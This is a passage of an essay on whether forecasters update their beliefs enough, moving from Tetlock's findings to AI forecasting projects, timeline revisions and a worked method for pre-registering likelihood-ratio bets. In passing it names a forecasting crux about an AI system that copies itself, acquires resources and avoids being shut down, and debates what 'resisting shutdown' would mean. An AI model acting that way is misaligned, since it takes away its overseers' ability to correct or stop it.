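Whether people underreact to information also depends on what they are asked to judge. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred what lay behind it, but overreacted when they revised their forecasts of future outcomes. Tetlock tested the first kind of judgment.

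The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (2024), by Ba, Bohren and Imas, predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the evidence is noisy. Both are surely true of world politics, yet Tetlock's experts underreacted. Unlike people in laboratory experiments, though, the experts had built careers on the views being tested.

### Do good forecasters take small steps?

A later study that Tetlock co-wrote, *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while those who made rare, large ones did worst. This might seem to vindicate the hedgehogs. The study used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. It followed 515 forecasters over 481 questions, most of them about world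 politics. Forecasters could revise their probabilities whenever they liked until a question closed.

Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because they had started closer to the truth and had less to correct. Those who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start, but they improved more as the news came in. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the forecast by 20 percentage points at each revision. The "superforecasters", whom the project picked from the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points each time.

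To find out whether small revisions were good in themselves, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger steps. Shrinking the steps by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% less accurate. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved accuracy by about 0.3% on average, and 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger steps. So even these forecasters were a little conservative, and telling them to move less would have made their forecasts worse. Forecasters who often re-entered their old number unchanged were also less accurate than those who rarely did.

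By a second check, however, the average forecaster was too volatile. When beliefs follow Bayes' rule, they should move on average only as much as uncertainty falls, so a forecast that keeps swinging back and forth without getting closer to an answer has moved too much. Only forecasters who took small steps moved about the right amount. A forecaster can overreact to news that means little and still end up short of where the evidence points.

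Small steps can add up to a full update because likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the evidence against the invented expert, 3 to 1 in total, arrives as ten equal and independent pieces of news during a campaign. Each piece should lower the expert's confidence by only about two points, but together they should lower it from 0.80 to 0.57. If the expert gives each piece less than a quarter of its proper weight, as the hedgehogs' exponent of 0.23 implies, confidence ends at 0.76. Tetlock measured the total change from before the forecast to after the result, and by then the hedgehogs should have made the full update, however many steps it took.

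## What does the finding teach about forecasting AI?

AI would suit Tetlock's test well, because experts on AI disagree sharply and new results arrive every few months. Nobody seems to have run the full test in this field. Several projects have done half of it, recording either what forecasters said would change their minds or how much their views later changed.

### The AI-risk collaboration

The closest successor to Tetlock's test is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which he wrote with Rosenberg, Karger and others. For this study, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A journal version, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", appeared in *Risk Analysis* in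 December 2025.

Half the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in a relevant field. The other half, who were worried about AI, were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and talked to opponents by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to their opponents' arguments. Each camp could summarise the other's case, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement very well.

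The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates of the risk as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics' other leading cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The concerned group's leading cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities were weak cruxes.

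For each crux, participants said how likely it was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it came true. This amounts to a reputational bet, except that participants gave the posterior directly, and the likelihood ratio can be calculated from it.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of the effects with a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true, and would move to 3.37% if it did. That would change the odds of catastrophe from 1:99 to about 1:29, so the sceptic thinks the crux is about 3.5 times as likely to come true if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. If the crux comes true and the sceptic moves only to 1.5%, they have made about a fifth of the prescribed shift. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to 0.41%, because the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, have to average 1%.

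Even a full update would leave this sceptic far below the concerned group's 20%. People can update on the evidence exactly as they said they would and still disagree, though their opponents might well call them stubborn.

The cruxes run until 2030, though some could come true sooner. There seems to be no published account of which have resolved, or of anyone going back to participants to see whether they changed their forecasts as they had said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's online archive, *adversarial-collab*, has data for such a follow-up, as it holds every participant's conditional forecasts under an alias.

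Anyone who tries the check may run into arguments about wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that one criterion was much harder than the others and would take a human team of engineers to meet. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that the two camps pictured different events. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried participant may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something that only technically counts. If the harmless version happens, the sceptic could fairly change their forecast by less than they said they would, but they would then have to change it by more than they said if the alarming version happened.

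### Was the small movement stubbornness?

We can't yet say, by Tetlock's measure, that anyone in the project updated too little, because the eight weeks consisted mainly of arguments and no one had said beforehand how much an argument should change their views.

The participants' own numbers also imply that they should expect to move little before 2030. In a typical pair of opponents, the estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer to the METR question should narrow that gap to about 21.5 on average. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because a larger chance would by itself put today's estimate above 0.1%.

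Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both camps thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. With dates four centuries apart, it is a little surprising that faster AI progress before 2030 didn't make a better crux.

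The case for stubbornness is stronger when it comes to the level of the sceptics' estimates. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned camp has the right picture, and that on this picture the risk is 20%. That alone contributes a full percentage point:

0.05 × 20% = 1%

A sceptic who estimates the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned camp's estimate of 20% is right. That is very little to give a group of informed people after 80 hours of work, and it resembles the way Tetlock's political experts left the rival view out of their forecasts. The calculation uses group medians and treats each camp as having one view, so it won't fit every sceptic. By contrast, a concerned participant whose overall estimate is 20% could be giving the sceptics a one-in-five chance of being right, if the participant's own view puts the risk at 25%.

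In both camps, one of the more informative questions was whether the participant's peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people suggests that they have learned something important, but conformity would produce the same answers.

Researchers in other fields who work with their opponents don't report many conversions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant objected that scientists' priors are irrelevant to science. But without a prior, we can't work out how far someone's beliefs should have shifted, so we can't say whether they updated properly.

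### Inaccurate forecasts and failures to update

The sceptics had come from a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran in 2022 and published as a journal article in 2025. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

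A September 2025 follow-up on the tournament's near-term questions found that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI then achieved. They had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

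Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also predicted faster early progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%.

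All of this concerns the accuracy of the forecasts, not how well the forecasters updated. Giving a 9.7% chance to something that happens is a poor forecast, but the forecaster fails to update only if they then change their mind too little. How much they should change it depends on what the rival view implied. The tournament's experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. If both groups thought a result about equally unlikely, seeing it happen gives them little reason to move from one group's view to the other's, but it does give both groups reason to take more seriously a third view, that AI is advancing faster than either group thought. Whether faster progress should also raise their estimates of extinction is a separate question, which they would have had to answer before the results came in.

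### What repeated surveys can measure

The institute has also measured how much forecasters change their forecasts. Every month it surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through a panel introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In the spring of 2026 it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The answer scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

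Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than that.

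The superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as the experts did. They may be better at updating, or they may have had more to correct, as their record on the tournament's questions suggests. The survey doesn't show which, because nobody had said how likely nine months of such progress would be if AI's eventual impact were larger or smaller. Oddly, many people also made large changes in opposite directions after the same nine months of news. Some of that is probably noise in how people use the scale.

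The survey could easily have used one of its other questions to run a proper test of whether panellists changed their forecasts by the right amount. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, counting the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In April, the survey could also have asked how likely such a jump by June would be if AGI (AI that can do nearly all office work at least as well as skilled professionals) were coming by 2035, and how likely it would be if AGI weren't. Those two answers would have been enough to show how far each panellist should have changed their AGI forecast after METR's report.

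A small pilot came closer to including such questions. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters forecast how much AI would speed up and change society if various hypothetical results came in. If any of those results have since occurred, asking the same 18 people again would be an easy way to check whether they changed their forecasts as much as they said they would.

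### The timeline revisions of 2026

In November 2026 two forecasting groups moved their predicted dates for very advanced AI much closer. Croxton (2026) reported on the shift among experts in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. As part of that shift, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about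 twice as fast as in the past. From this, the group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Its most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

Neither the size of such a revision nor the size of the surprise shows whether the forecaster was admirably open or overreacted. Suppose a forecaster had put 0.20 on a view that AI research will soon automate itself and 0.80 on a slower view, and that the observed speed-up had a 0.04 chance if the slower view was right. If it had a 0.40 chance under the fast view, the likelihood ratio is 10 and confidence in the fast view should rise to 0.71. If it had only a 0.08 chance, the ratio is 2 and confidence should rise to 0.33. A forecaster who went to 0.50 would have made 58% of the prescribed shift in the first case and 225% of it in the second. Anyone who picks the 0.40 or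 the 0.08 after seeing the result can therefore make the same revision look too small or too large.

The AI Futures Project was in a better position than most because it already had a computer model that simulated many possible futures. It kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which applies Bayes' rule by counting cases. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The group weighed that date alongside simpler extrapolations, which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

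There were good reasons to be careful. METR's estimate of the total speed-up was rough. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising, and filtering on a single figure treats it as exact. Getting a result that was so unlikely under a model is also a reason to doubt the model, and Lifland and colleagues listed ways theirs might be wrong. So even people who fix their likelihoods in advance can honestly disagree about the right posterior, though much less than they would otherwise.

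Underupdating can be visible even when forecasters haven't stated any likelihoods. Forecasters who revise too little tend to move further in the same direction later, so their revisions come in runs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows such a run in Kokotajlo's median date, which went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, about 2030 in November and December 2030 in January 2026. The direction then changed, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's dates slightly closer again in August, and the big revision followed in November.

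FutureSearch, which tracks such forecasts, found a similar pattern among more forecasters. Most of those it followed moved their dates later during 2025, then everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

This is weak evidence of underupdating. Six revisions by one person are far too few, and they don't all concern the same milestone. The forecasters FutureSearch tracks read the same news and each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A median date also tends to move later with each month the event doesn't happen, even without other news, which would explain some of the run in 2025. It would be better to track the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date. If forecasters are updating that probability properly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision from their last one.

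### How to make the bet in advance

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) made a useful start by suggesting that very fast progress might have meant AI completing software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 50% reliability, by August 2025. Actual progress was somewhat faster than in the past but well short of that pace. To turn such a comparison into a reputational bet, a forecaster has to choose the milestone beforehand and say how likely it is under each view.

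Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident (an invented figure) that AI will increasingly automate its own development. The rival view is that shortages of computing power and slow experiments will hold this back. The forecaster's milestone is that, by the end of 2027, METR or a similar group will estimate that AI is at least tripling the rate of progress at a leading company.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Probability if own view is right | Probability if rival view is right | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in own view should become |
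|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three times as fast | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Less than three times as fast | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.37 |

If the milestone is missed, the forecaster's probability for their view should fall from 0.70 (odds of 7:3) to 0.37 (odds of 7:12). A forecaster who updated like Tetlock's average hedgehog would still be at 0.64.

Writing the numbers down makes it harder to say later that the forecast was only off on timing. A forecaster who thinks the speed-up could easily come a year late should give the milestone a probability below 0.80 at the outset. At 0.60, missing the milestone would lower confidence only to 0.54, but reaching it would also raise confidence by less, to 0.88.

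The original numbers need to be kept where the forecaster can't revise them, because hindsight bias would otherwise make a miss look less surprising than it was. It also helps to have someone who holds the rival view fill in the second column, rather than have the forecaster guess what a rival would say, as Tetlock's experts had to. Even an impressive milestone is useful only if the two views make different predictions about it.
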